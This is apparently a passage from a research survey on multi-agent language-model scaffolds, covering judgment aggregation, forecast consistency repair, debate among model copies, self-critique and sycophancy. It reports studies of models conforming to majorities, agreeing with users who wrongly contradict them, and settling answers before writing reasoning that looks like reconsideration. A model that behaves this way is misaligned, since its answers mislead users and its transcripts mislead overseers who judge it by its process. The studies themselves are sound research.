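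Combining numerical estimates can also produce inconsistent results. In an example from *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026), three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Their median estimates are €106,000 and 26 million workers, which imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, but their median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. Averaging the estimates also gives three inconsistent figures.

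### The theorem and the ways around it

List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can avoid the problem while meeting a few modest conditions. Their theorem covers any group of two or more that judges at least two separate propositions, their conjunction and its negation. The conditions are:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of members' views, provided that each member's own views are rational.
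- Anonymity: it gives every member equal weight.
- Systematicity: the group's answer on a proposition depends only on the members' answers on it, and in the same way for every proposition.
- Collective rationality: the group accepts each proposition or its negation (completeness), never accepts both (consistency), and accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted (deductive closure).

The contract case shows why these conditions conflict. "Valid contract", "breach" and "not liable" each have two supporters out of three, so anonymity and systematicity require the group to accept all three or none. Accepting all three is contradictory. If the group accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "liable", which implies the valid contract it did not accept.

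List and Pettit describe six ways out, each of which gives up one condition.

| Condition given up | What the group does | A scaffold that does this |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Members bring their views closer before voting | Runs a debate until the answers line up |
| Anonymity | One member decides | Uses one designated model's answers, whatever the others say |
| Systematicity | Some propositions take priority | Votes on premises and derives the conclusion |
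| Completeness | The group accepts only propositions with special support | Returns no verdict unless the runs are unanimous |
| Consistency | The group accepts every majority judgment and all that follows | Outputs both "liable" and "not liable" |
| Deductive closure | The group accepts majority judgments but not what follows | Outputs the bottom row of the contract table |

They consider the last two unattractive because such judgments could hardly guide action. A conclusion-based procedure also gives up completeness if the group needs a view on the premises, since "not liable" doesn't show which premises failed.

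The fourth escape, a supermajority rule, needs a high threshold. With k propositions, counting a proposition and its negation as one, the rule guarantees consistency if support must exceed (k − 1)/k. The contract case has three propositions, so support must exceed two thirds, which means all three runs have to agree. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a supermajority rule with a threshold of 66%. Two runs out of three would meet that threshold, so a scaffold that applied this rule to each question separately would still contradict itself.

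### Which verdict is more likely to be right

Suppose each run judges each premise correctly 70% of the time, independently of the other premise and the other runs. If the defendant really is liable, a run gets both premises right only 49% of the time. With 11 runs, the premise-based procedure reaches the right verdict about 85% of the time and the conclusion-based one about 47%. If there was a contract but no breach, the conclusion-based procedure is right more often, about 99% of the time compared with 93%, because it is biased towards "not liable".

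In the case of the liable defendant, as the number of runs grows, a contradiction becomes almost certain, with majorities accepting both premises and rejecting the conclusion. Dietrich and List prove, in an extension of Condorcet's jury theorem, that contradictions disappear in large groups if the members are independent, alike and competent on every question. They call these assumptions very unrealistic for people. Runs of one model meet the first two more easily than people do, but the runs in this example aren't competent on the conclusion.

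Yet 70%, 70% and 49% are coherent as probabilities. Each run gives one consistent description of the case, so the shares of runs that accept each statement always satisfy the laws of probability. The contradiction appears only when the scaffold turns each share into a yes or a no. List and Pettit's theorem doesn't cover degrees of confidence, so a scaffold that keeps the shares, or has a Bayesian controller, can avoid the dilemma until it has to act. It can then choose a verdict by weighing how bad each kind of mistake would be.

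### When a group counts as an agent

A group that pursues a purpose also has to keep its decisions consistent over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it votes on whether to cut other spending, which it must do if it won't borrow. A majority may oppose those cuts even though each member's own views are consistent. If so, the party has to overrule that majority or reverse an earlier decision.

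In their later work on group agency, List and Pettit count a group as an agent with attitudes of its own when its procedures keep those attitudes consistent over time, even when that means overriding a majority of its members. Porello (2017), in *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes*, explains why simple vote counting isn't enough. An agent can't hold contradictory commitments at the same time, so a group whose votes produce them can't be treated as an agent. Porello weakens the logic so that premises supported by different majorities don't commit the group to a conclusion that requires the same majority to support both.

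A purchasing agent could face the party's problem within a week. Suppose it votes on Monday to spend at most $47,000 on pumps, on Tuesday to use only a supplier that is never late, and on Wednesday to order from one of the three suppliers. Alder charges more than $47,000 and the other two are sometimes late, so no order can satisfy all three decisions. To pass List and Pettit's test, the scaffold would need to store its commitments, check each new decision against them, and have a rule for what to revise when they conflict.

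Most common scaffolds lack at least one of these. A plain majority vote has none. A ReAct loop keeps earlier text in the prompt during a task, but nothing requires the model to look for contradictions in it. A memory file can keep Monday's limit for months, but the scaffold may have no procedure for noticing that Wednesday's order breaks it. Debate may expose a contradiction between runs, but it leaves no lasting record unless the scaffold adds one. The Bayesian controller comes closest because it stores its beliefs and has a rule for updating them, but it covers only the questions its designers included. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) notes that combining linked judgments takes a lot of computation, so a scaffold with a long record might have to check only part of it.

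### Are runs of one model like members of a group?

A judge still disagrees the day after the court overrules her, but a run ends when it returns its answer, so it has no lasting view for the group to override. Three runs that disagree about a contract resemble one hesitant person at least as much as a court. A defender of the model view can say that the dilemma shows an undecided model whose indecision the scaffold summarised badly. The coherent shares of 70%, 70% and 49% support this reading.

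The theorem's conditions are also harder to justify for runs than for people. Citizens can claim an equal say, but it is hard to see why a run could. Dietrich and List defend a condition close to systematicity partly because, without it, members can sometimes steer the result by misreporting their views. Separate runs of the same prompt have no obvious reason to misreport. A scaffold can therefore give priority to the premises, or to one run, and the main possible drawback is lower accuracy.

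The comparison favours the system view, however, when commitments have to last over time. The party's members can remember January's promise, but model calls have no memory of earlier calls, so if anything stays committed to Monday's spending limit all week, it is the system. The analogy with human groups is closer when the system's members are different models, or agents with their own memory files.

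### Repairing inconsistent forecasts

Calls can also contradict one another because each answers a different but related question. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures this by treating a model's probabilities as betting prices. Suppose a model gives one candidate a 50% chance of winning an election and all the others combined a 70% chance. A trader can sell a bet on each outcome at those prices, with a $1 payout for the winning bet, and so collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whoever wins.

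Making a guaranteed profit from inconsistent prices is called arbitrage. In the full measure, prices move as the trader bets, and the inconsistency score is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. For an event with probability p and its negation with probability q, the score is:

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This is 0 when p and q add up to 1, about 0.01 when they are 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.04 when they are 0.5 and 0.7. Paleka and colleagues counted a value of 0.01 or more as a failure. They applied ten consistency checks in all, including ones for paraphrases and conditional probabilities. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of question pairs from forecasting sites and 52% of those based on news articles.

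Less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared the inconsistency scores with Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The correlation was 0.62 on one set of questions and 0.49 on the other. They attribute part of this to better models being both more consistent and more accurate.

They then tried to repair GPT-4o-mini's forecasts. Their program asked the model related questions, calculated the consistent probabilities that the trader would move the prices to, and returned the adjusted forecast. In the election example, forecasts of 50% and 70% would become about 40% and 60%. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they weren't reliably more accurate or more consistent on other checks. Consistent forecasts can still be worthless, since a forecaster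 that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks.

Newer findings differ on how common the problem is. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models understand when events exclude or contain one another. But Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found large inconsistencies when GPT-5.1, with web search, forecast related events in separate calls. The sum of its probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points (root-mean-square error). A model may understand how two events are related and still give conflicting answers when it sees only one question at a time.

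Yuan and colleagues illustrate the risk of repairing such forecasts mechanically. In their example, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, but the larger win can't be more likely than the smaller one. The nearest consistent pair is 45% for both. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the repair makes the correct first forecast incorrect. The total squared error relative to the true probabilities still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, and this kind of repair can never increase it. But the repair can worsen the one forecast that a user wanted.

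Instead, they trained a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to revise groups of related forecasts after reading GPT-5.1's reasoning for each. The test covered 1,587 questions published after the small model's release. In the table, a sum violation means the probabilities of alternatives covering every outcome don't add up to 1, and an order violation means a narrower event gets a higher probability than a broader one.

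| Method | Brier score | Sum violations | Order violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model revises the forecasts | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Ten runs combined | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained model revises the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The two methods that achieved perfect consistency did less for accuracy than simply combining ten runs, and one of them reduced it. Without GPT-5.1's reasoning, the small trained model's improvement in accuracy fell to 2.7%, so most of the gain depended on the evidence behind the forecasts. That model had also been trained on the outcomes of earlier questions, so greater consistency can't explain all of the improvement.

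Averaging ten independent runs cut the squared sum violations by 42%. If the inconsistency were pure noise, the cut should have been about 90%, which suggests that more than half of the inconsistency was systematic. This supports the model view's claim about the source of contradictions, although the repair took place outside GPT-5.1 and left its weights unchanged. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites experiments in which training made models themselves more coherent, so repairs can be made in the model as well as in a scaffold.

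### What would settle the point

Researchers could give agents long tasks with linked decisions and trace each contradiction in the logs to its source. Some contradictions would appear within a single call, some would recur no matter how many runs the researchers averaged, and others would appear only when the scaffold combined consistent answers. They could then add a record of commitments, a check and a rule for revision to agents built on several models, and measure both accuracy and consistency.

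The strongest evidence for the system view would be that many contradictions came from combining consistent answers, and that the additions removed those contradictions without making decisions worse. Contradictions that recurred in every scaffold would instead suggest that the model is the source. If the same additions helped with some models but only made others consistently wrong, researchers would have to test each configuration separately.

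## What discussion between copies of a model does to their shared biases

Copies of a model can't correct its usual mistakes by voting, but they might by exchanging arguments. On the system view, discussion should remove errors that a single copy would keep. On the model view, copies with the same bias should find one another's arguments for it convincing, so discussion may strengthen the bias. On the third view, the outcome depends on which models take part and what the scaffold shows them.

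### The hope behind debate

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* presented the method in 2023 as a way for copies of a model to find one another's mistakes and agree on a better answer. It reported gains for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, now long out of date, on tasks such as arithmetic and writing biographies. In some cases every copy started with a wrong answer and the group finished with the right one, which a vote among their first answers could not have produced. The paper also described the copies as "agreeable", so some of their agreement may have come from a tendency to give in.

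*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reviews later comparisons that gave voting and debate the same amount of computation, and reports that debate among identical copies often failed to beat a vote.

### Why discussion alone leaves accuracy where it was

Choi and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain their finding that voting without debate did better on average. In their model, each copy holds a degree of belief in every possible answer. It draws an answer at random according to those beliefs, reads the other copies' answers, and raises its belief in each answer based on how many copies gave it.

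Drawing balls from an urn works the same way. Suppose each of five copies has an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. A copy answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so it is right 60% of the time. It then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball for each. On average three answers are right, which gives 9 right balls out of 15, still 60%. If all five answers are right, the share rises to 11 out of 15, or 73%. If only one is right, it falls to 7 out of 15, or 47%. A single round can change a copy's belief a lot, but the average change is zero.

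A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. Choi and colleagues prove that a copy's belief in the right answer is a martingale if the agents it reads hold, on average, the same belief in that answer as it does. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition. The copies count answers without being able to tell which are right, so reading a wrong answer raises a copy's belief in it just as reading a right one does.

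Discussion can make a later majority vote slightly less accurate. In the urn example, the vote is right 68.3% of the time before discussion and 67.5% of the time afterwards. Each copy is still right 60% of the time, but the chance results of the first round now affect all of them, so their errors are correlated.

Real models read arguments as well as answers, and good arguments might persuade them more often than bad ones. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the theorem alongside a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues that gives conditions under which debate beats a vote. In Hu and colleagues' theorem, an answer that strongly fits the truth makes right answers more likely in the next round. The two results are compatible because they assume different things about whether the copies can recognise a good answer.

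Choi and colleagues estimated how much debate would improve if copies always recognized the right answer, by preventing any copy that gave it from changing its answer. With this change, the small Qwen2.5-7B averaged 82.9% across their seven benchmarks after five rounds of debate, compared with about 71% for ordinary debate and 76.9% for a plain vote. No working agent could use this method, since it needs the answer key. When the researchers instead nudged the copies towards the majority's answer, debate reached about 76% at best, no better than voting without debate. Without either intervention, the average accuracy of the individual copies stayed almost the same from round to round, as the theorem predicts.

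### Debate compared with separate reflection

Debate gives a model extra computation as well as other opinions, so an experiment has to separate their effects. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Convinced Whom?*, using 2,400 questions about knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and safety. Three copies of a model answered each question and then debated it for three rounds. In a control condition, which they call reflection, the three copies reconsidered their own answers, also for three rounds, without seeing one another's. The models were recent but small, with 8 to 10 billion parameters.

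| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after debate, compared with a vote on the first answers | +1.2 points | +0.5 (could be chance) | +1.2 |
| Unanimous wrong answers, compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Changed answers already settled before the copy wrote its reasons: debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| The same: reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

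The first two rows show that debate made the groups slightly more accurate but also unanimously wrong more often. Both can happen because debate increases agreement on both right and wrong answers. A group that would have been wrong by two votes to one is now wrong by three to none, and its decision is no worse than before. The added agreement does harm when someone relies on it. For instance, a firm that sends only split decisions to a human reviewer would catch fewer errors after a debate than after separate reflection.

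Batra and colleagues also ran 600 of the questions for twelve rounds. Of the groups that disagreed at the start, 94% to 99% were unanimous by the end of the debate, compared with about 36% under reflection. The formula for the effective number of independent votes gives only 1.02 to 1.07 for three debaters on these questions, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three reflecting copies.

Most of this agreement came from the minority switching to the majority's answer. When a group started with a two-to-one split and was unanimous after three rounds, it ended on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. Debate therefore usually gave the same answer as a vote would have, and it erased the evidence that one copy had disagreed. Unanimous errors also came most often from the original majority.

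### Answers that change before the reasons

The last two rows of the table come from a test of when copies change their answers. Batra and colleagues took responses in which a copy had changed its answer, stopped the copy after it had read the others' messages but before it wrote any reasoning, and made it choose an option immediately. With Qwen, this forced answer matched the eventual new answer in 65.4% of the changes made during debate but only 22.3% of those made during reflection.

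Two further checks on Qwen support the result. Adding neutral filler text before the forced answer hardly changed the gap between debate and reflection. Adding reasoning the model had written for a different question shrank the gap from 43.0 points to 4.6, so text that merely looked like reasoning didn't preserve the effect.

In many debates, then, a copy's change of answer is settled before it writes its reasons. This is a problem for anyone who judges a system by its process, because the transcript may look like careful reconsideration when the decision was already made. However, between a third and a half of the changes during debate were not yet settled when the copies finished reading.

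The copies also responded to one another's reasoning. When Batra and colleagues showed Qwen only another copy's reasoning, without its final answer, the effect was more than twice as large as when they showed only the answer (1.31 compared with 0.59 on a log-odds scale). A defender of the system view could say that the copies respond to reasons but do so while reading. The experiment doesn't show whether they respond more to good reasons than to bad ones.

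Some influences had nothing to do with the argument. Relabelling another copy's message as the reader's own earlier opinion, without changing a word of it, multiplied the odds that the reader would choose that message's answer by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Since every copy is the same model, the author's identity doesn't indicate who is right. The models behaved more sensibly when a message came with a description of its source. All three gave more weight to a stated record of accuracy than to professional status, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a source with no description.

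If reading the other copies' messages determines many of a copy's decisions, a scaffold could record that copy's evidence before showing it any of those messages. *When Debate Amplifies Risk* (2026) reports that this kind of commitment protects debates about safety from social bias.

### How a small lean becomes a consensus

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, borrows a model from physics to explain how a group can become far more biased than its members. The model describes magnets, in which many small parts tend to line up with their neighbours. For a choice between two options, the equation is:

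m(t + 1) = tanh[(J m(t) + h) / T]

Here m(t) is the group's average position in round t. It is +1 if every agent chooses one option, −1 if every agent chooses the other, and 0 if the group is evenly split. J is conformity, the strength of the pull towards the group's position. The initial lean, h, is the agents' own preference for one option. T is noise, which an engineer can increase by raising the sampling temperature. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1.

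Suppose J = 1 and the agents have a slight lean of h = 0.05. With little noise, at T = 0.5, a group that starts evenly split moves to 0.10 after one round, then to 0.29, 0.59 and 0.86, and settles near 0.97. About 98% of the agents then choose the favoured option, although only 55% would do so without group pressure. At T = 2, the group settles near 0.05, a split of about 52 to 48. The change happens around J/T = 1 (here, T = 1), where the same lean takes the group to about 0.5.

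A large vote would magnify the lean too, but its count would still show the division. Under the equation, discussion removes the division itself.

At T = 0.5 the outcome also depends on the starting split. If the first answers go against the lean by more than about 0.10, the group moves further against it and settles near −0.95. In a group of ten, a first split of six to four against the favoured option would be enough to cause this. The same configuration could therefore reach confident but opposite verdicts on different runs.

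The equation describes very large groups. Okawa shows that the change from division to consensus should be more gradual in debates among three to ten agents, and weaker when each agent reads fewer of the others. She tested the theory on eleven models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. They cover a wider range of sizes than the models in most debate studies, but all date from 2025 or earlier. The two tasks, choosing between two symbols and deciding whether Jane or John should do certain jobs, had no right answer. At low temperatures, groups went from weak preferences to near-unanimity within a few rounds, much as the theory predicts.

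The models differed greatly in conformity, so results about debate for one model may not hold for another. On the task with Jane and John, Okawa's estimates of J were positive for the Llama models and highest for DeepSeek, but negative for the GPT models. A negative J means that agents move away from the group, so conformity can't explain every biased consensus.

### Investment advice and judging

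Okawa then tested tasks closer to real use. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest model in its family, recommended share portfolios over seven rounds of debate. At temperatures below 0.5, a modest preference for American companies became a consensus within a round or two, and the portfolios' returns relative to the world market were lower than at higher temperatures. A concentration in American shares isn't necessarily irrational, and returns depend on the period chosen. Okawa's study of judging had a better standard of comparison, human ratings. Groups of six copies of either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 compared replies written by the two models. At low temperatures, the groups preferred their own model's replies more strongly and agreed less often with the human ratings.

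The theory also predicts that mixing different agents will weaken a biased consensus, because they respond to the group in different ways. Okawa estimated J and h from groups of three identical agents, and these estimates closely predicted how a group of one GPT-4.1, one Llama 405B and one DeepSeek would behave. As she varied the strength of the lean, groups of identical agents ended between −0.7 and 0.5, while mixed groups ended between −0.5 and 0.2. Mixing copies of one model at slightly different temperatures also reduced bias and improved performance on the investment and judging tasks.

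These results are encouraging, but mixed groups still ended up biased. Agents' biases can partly cancel out only when they point in opposite directions. Kim and colleagues found that different models often choose the same wrong answer, so a mixed group may keep the errors its members share.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared debate with a design in which models judge separately, in *Judging with Many Minds*. In the debate, a judge scores two replies, a critic challenges the scores, and the judge decides whether to revise them. In the other design, several models judge the replies, and a "meta-judge" reads their judgments and either selects one or writes its own. The researchers measured four biases by changing something that shouldn't matter and counting how often the verdict stayed the same. To measure position bias, for example, they swapped the order of the two replies.

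The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict after the swap on two sets of replies.

| Set-up | MT-Bench | CALM-Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini judges alone | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| Three rounds of debate with a copy of itself | 64.8% | 69.2% |
| Three rounds of debate with a critic free of position bias | 83.1% | 81.5% |
| Meta-judge writes a verdict after reading four judgments | 81.9% | 85.4% |
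| The same, with the bias-free judge as a fifth | 81.7% | 86.3% |

Debate lowered consistency on all four biases and for every pairing of models tested. Nearly all of the drop came in the first round, and later rounds changed consistency little. Larger models also became less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 gave the same verdict after a swap 82.1% of the time when judging alone and 71.5% after one round of debate with a copy of itself. The meta-judge was usually within about two points of a single judge, and it sometimes did better on position bias when it had more judgments to read.

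The bias-free critic was an older model, Qwen1.5-32B, modified so that the order of the replies doesn't affect its judgment. It prevented the fall for GPT-4o-mini and raised consistency slightly above what that judge achieved alone. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, consistency after three rounds was just above the single judge's on one set of replies and below it on the other. Adding the modified Qwen model to the meta-judge's pool made little difference. When the meta-judge had to select a judgment, it did not favor the unbiased one.

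Part of the fall in consistency during debate may be noise. A judge that sometimes changes its verdict at random will sometimes do so when the replies are swapped, and the consistency score counts that as bias. Ma and colleagues also encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, which could change a verdict whatever the order of the replies. Their results are good evidence that this form of debate makes judges less reliable, but weaker evidence that it strengthens a bias in one direction. Okawa's experiments measure such a bias directly.

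### Cases in which discussion helped

The most striking result in favour of discussion comes from medicine. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations* (Ke, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used 16 cases in which a cognitive bias had led doctors to a wrong diagnosis. Copies of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, played the members of a medical team. One junior doctor gave a first diagnosis and another argued against it. In the most successful version, a senior doctor also looked for cognitive biases in the first diagnosis, and a fourth agent recorded the findings.

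The first diagnosis was wrong in all 80 runs, five for each case. After the discussion, the right diagnosis was among the team's top two in 61 runs (76%). In one case, a young woman had sharp chest pain and an X-ray that her doctors had read as normal. The first agent diagnosed a blood clot in the lung. After discussion, the team correctly concluded that her lung had collapsed and that her doctors had missed it on the X-ray. Without the senior doctor, the team was right in 51 runs.

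The improvement from zero to 76% exaggerates the benefit of discussion. Ke and colleagues instructed the first agent to jump to conclusions, chose cases known to mislead doctors, and scored one diagnosis at the start but two at the end. Fifteen of the cases were already published, so the model may have seen them in training. The study also had no control in which a single copy reconsidered its diagnosis with the same advice about bias. The comparison between teams is more informative because both had the same hasty first agent, but a difference of ten runs over 16 cases could be due to chance.

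Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, give a more general account. For debate to beat a vote, at least one agent has to propose the right answer, and the group has to prefer it for a reason other than how many agents support it. They use "recoverable headroom" to mean the share of questions on which an agent proposes the right answer but it loses the vote. Suppose that on 100 questions a vote is right on 70, the right answer loses the vote on 15, and nobody proposes it on the other 15. If debate corrects 6 of the questions where the right answer lost, finds the right answer to 1 where nobody had proposed it, and changes 4 of the vote's right answers to wrong ones, the net gain is 3 questions.

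When Zhao and colleagues ran the same debates with two small models, debate did no better than a vote for Qwen2.5-3B but did better for the newer Qwen3-4B. On eight sets of questions, Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% with ordinary debate and 71.6% with a vote over 20 calls. Most of this difference came from 60 questions about morality, on which accuracy was 30% with the vote and 50% with debate. Over the other seven sets, the average gain was about 0.8 points. The vote's low accuracy on the moral questions suggests that it was repeating the model's usual mistakes.

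One way to supply more right answers is to make many slightly different versions of a model by adding small random changes to its weights. A team is then chosen so that its members are right on different questions, instead of for their individual scores. In one study, these teams averaged higher accuracy than ordinary debate. This diversity doesn't by itself help a group recognise a right answer. According to *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), it improves the starting answers without changing the neutral process in Choi and colleagues' theorem. The same paper shows that discussion does move towards the truth if agents state their confidence and are more confident when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches a similar result for models that training has made better at criticising what they read.

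In the more successful cases, some agent was better placed to find the right answer, for example because it was free of position bias or had the task of looking for hasty conclusions. Only giving copies different identities is less reliable. When Choi and colleagues assigned roles such as doctor, lawyer and mathematician to copies of Qwen2.5-7B, debate beat voting by less than two points on medical questions and lost to it by almost five on school mathematics.

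Of these examples, the medical team best supports the system view, because every member had the same weights. If the result holds under better controls, it would mean that a scaffold can correct a model's error just by dividing the work differently among its copies. The bias-free critic supports the system view less, since the correction came from a model that lacked the bias. Ordinary debate among identical copies fits the model view better. GPT and DeepSeek differed in conformity, and the two Qwen models differed in what they gained, as one would expect if only configurations can be assessed.

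### What would settle the point

Most of this evidence comes from small or old models, so the experiments need repeating with current large ones. Researchers could take questions that a model usually gets wrong and compare ordinary debate, debate with assigned critics, debate among different models and separate reflection, giving each method the same number of model calls. They would also need questions that the model usually gets right, to count the answers that discussion changes from right to wrong.

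If assigned critics regularly corrected a model's usual errors when reflection with the same instructions did not, the exchange itself would be responsible for the improvement, which would strongly support the system view. If only adding a different model helped, that would favour the model view. If the best arrangement for one model made another perform worse, nobody could recommend debate for a particular configuration without testing it first.

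## Self-critique and errors carried along a chain of calls

Calls in a vote or debate work on the same question, but agents also make calls in sequence, where a later call reviews or builds on an earlier one's output. If the system view is right, review should catch errors before they spread. If the model view is right, a model reviewing its own work should miss the same errors again. On the third view, review should help some combinations of model and task and harm others.

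### When a second look can help

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why a model that can correct its own answer didn't give the right one in the first place. One possible explanation is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives this as the general reason evaluation tends to be easier, since producing an answer means searching through many possibilities and judging one doesn't. The other possible explanation is that the reviewer has information the writer lacked, such as the result of running the code.

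Even a reviewer with one of these advantages can do damage by changing right answers. Suppose a model's first answers are right with probability a, and its review corrects a fraction f of the wrong ones and spoils a fraction b of the right ones. Review raises accuracy only if:

(1 − a) × f > a × b

For self-review to improve the accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time, the model has to correct wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones. If it corrects 30% of its wrong answers but changes 5% of its right ones to wrong, its accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%. The required ratio is higher for models that are more accurate before review.

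In mathematics, some models seem to be better at checking steps than at getting them right. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check each step of their own solutions to very hard problems, and compared their verdicts with those of human annotators. All three judged more steps correctly than they had written correctly. A checker that approved every step would be right only as often as the steps were, so these models must have rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. To improve their solutions, they would still have had to fix the errors they caught.

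The advantage of checking answers over producing them is less certain for facts. A model asked when a company was founded has little to search through, and it may rely on the same memory when it checks the date. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an experiment in which one model checked answers to factual questions no better than it produced them, though the paper argues that this result doesn't hold for facts in general. It also cites tasks on which models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

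### Early tests of unaided review

Huang and colleagues tested models from 2023, which are now long out of date. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer without outside help, and answered again. In a second version of the test, the program checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the reviews as soon as the answer was right.

| Accuracy | First answer | One review | Two reviews | Reviews guided by the answer key |
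|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Unaided review lowered accuracy in every row. On the mathematics questions, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time and replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. The common-sense test was multiple choice, and its wrong options often looked relevant, so asking for a review may have pushed the model towards them. The GPT-4 figures come from samples of 200 questions, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

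Some earlier studies used the answer key as in the last column, which helps explain why they were more optimistic. The key gives the system new information and also keeps the model from changing right answers to wrong ones. With the key used this way, even random guessing would raise the score on a multiple-choice test.

Huang and colleagues also rechecked a gain reported for Self-Refine on a task of writing text under set constraints. The published score rose from 44.0 to 67.0 after self-critique, but the self-critique prompt had explained the task more fully than the first prompt. With a more informative first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before self-critique and 75.1 after it.

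Three years later, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, finds that it is still unresolved whether models can reliably correct their own reasoning unaided. Better models might even benefit less from trying. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper attributes this to stronger models making fewer but "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct. If so, the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that the stronger model is a worse reviewer. But three models are too few to establish a trend.

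### Errors that a model corrects only in other people's work

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it or because it fails to use that knowledge. To separate these cases, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 = 3, in the user's message in one condition and in the model's own unfinished reply in the other. The model then continued that reply.

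The "blind spot" is the share of this ability that a model loses when the error is its own. For example, a model has a blind spot of 1 − 20/80 = 75% if it reaches the right answer 80% of the time when a user supplies the error and 20% of the time when the error is in its own reply. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Among commercial models, it was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

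Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time without this word and 79.3% with it. With reasoning mode on, it scored 89.4%. Reasoning models generally had little or no blind spot.

Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In several widely used training collections, the typical answer contains no words that could mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 and 170 such words. Training Llama-3.1-8B on only 5,306 examples from one of these two collections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

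This looks promising for scaffolds, since a program can easily add "Wait" or present a draft as someone else's. It also fits the debate experiments, in which a message influenced a model more when the researchers relabelled it as the model's own earlier opinion.

However, the 64.5% figure applies to errors that Tsui inserted. Some further tests used errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these errors to the model as a user's, it caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The model clearly knew enough to catch those, but the others may have been beyond its knowledge. Presenting a draft as someone else's therefore recovers some mistakes, but on these figures the reviewer still misses about nine in ten or more of those the writer left, much as the model view predicts. Tsui also measured the blind spot only on cases that contain an error, so the tests don't measure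 how often the same prompts would make a model abandon a right answer.

Reasoning models correct many of their errors before they answer, so a separate review has to find the errors that remain. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) includes such models in its tests of further revision. It gives reasons to assess each combination of model, task and review procedure separately, as someone holding the third view would recommend.

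### Asking a model to reconsider

Some scaffolds pause for a user's comments or ask the model to think again. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) tested whether such pauses increase sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Six models judged whether 200 hotel reviews, half of them fabricated, were genuine. In the first condition, the model answered once. In the second, the user then asked, "Are you sure?" In the third, the user contradicted the model's answer, whatever it was. In the fourth, the model listed three reasons for its answer and three against it, then answered again. The table gives averages calculated from each model's results.

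| | One answer | "Are you sure?" | User contradicts | Model lists reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews judged "truthful" | 59.8% | 62.8% | 70.9% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy | 60.4% | 58.6% | 54.2% | 56.9% |

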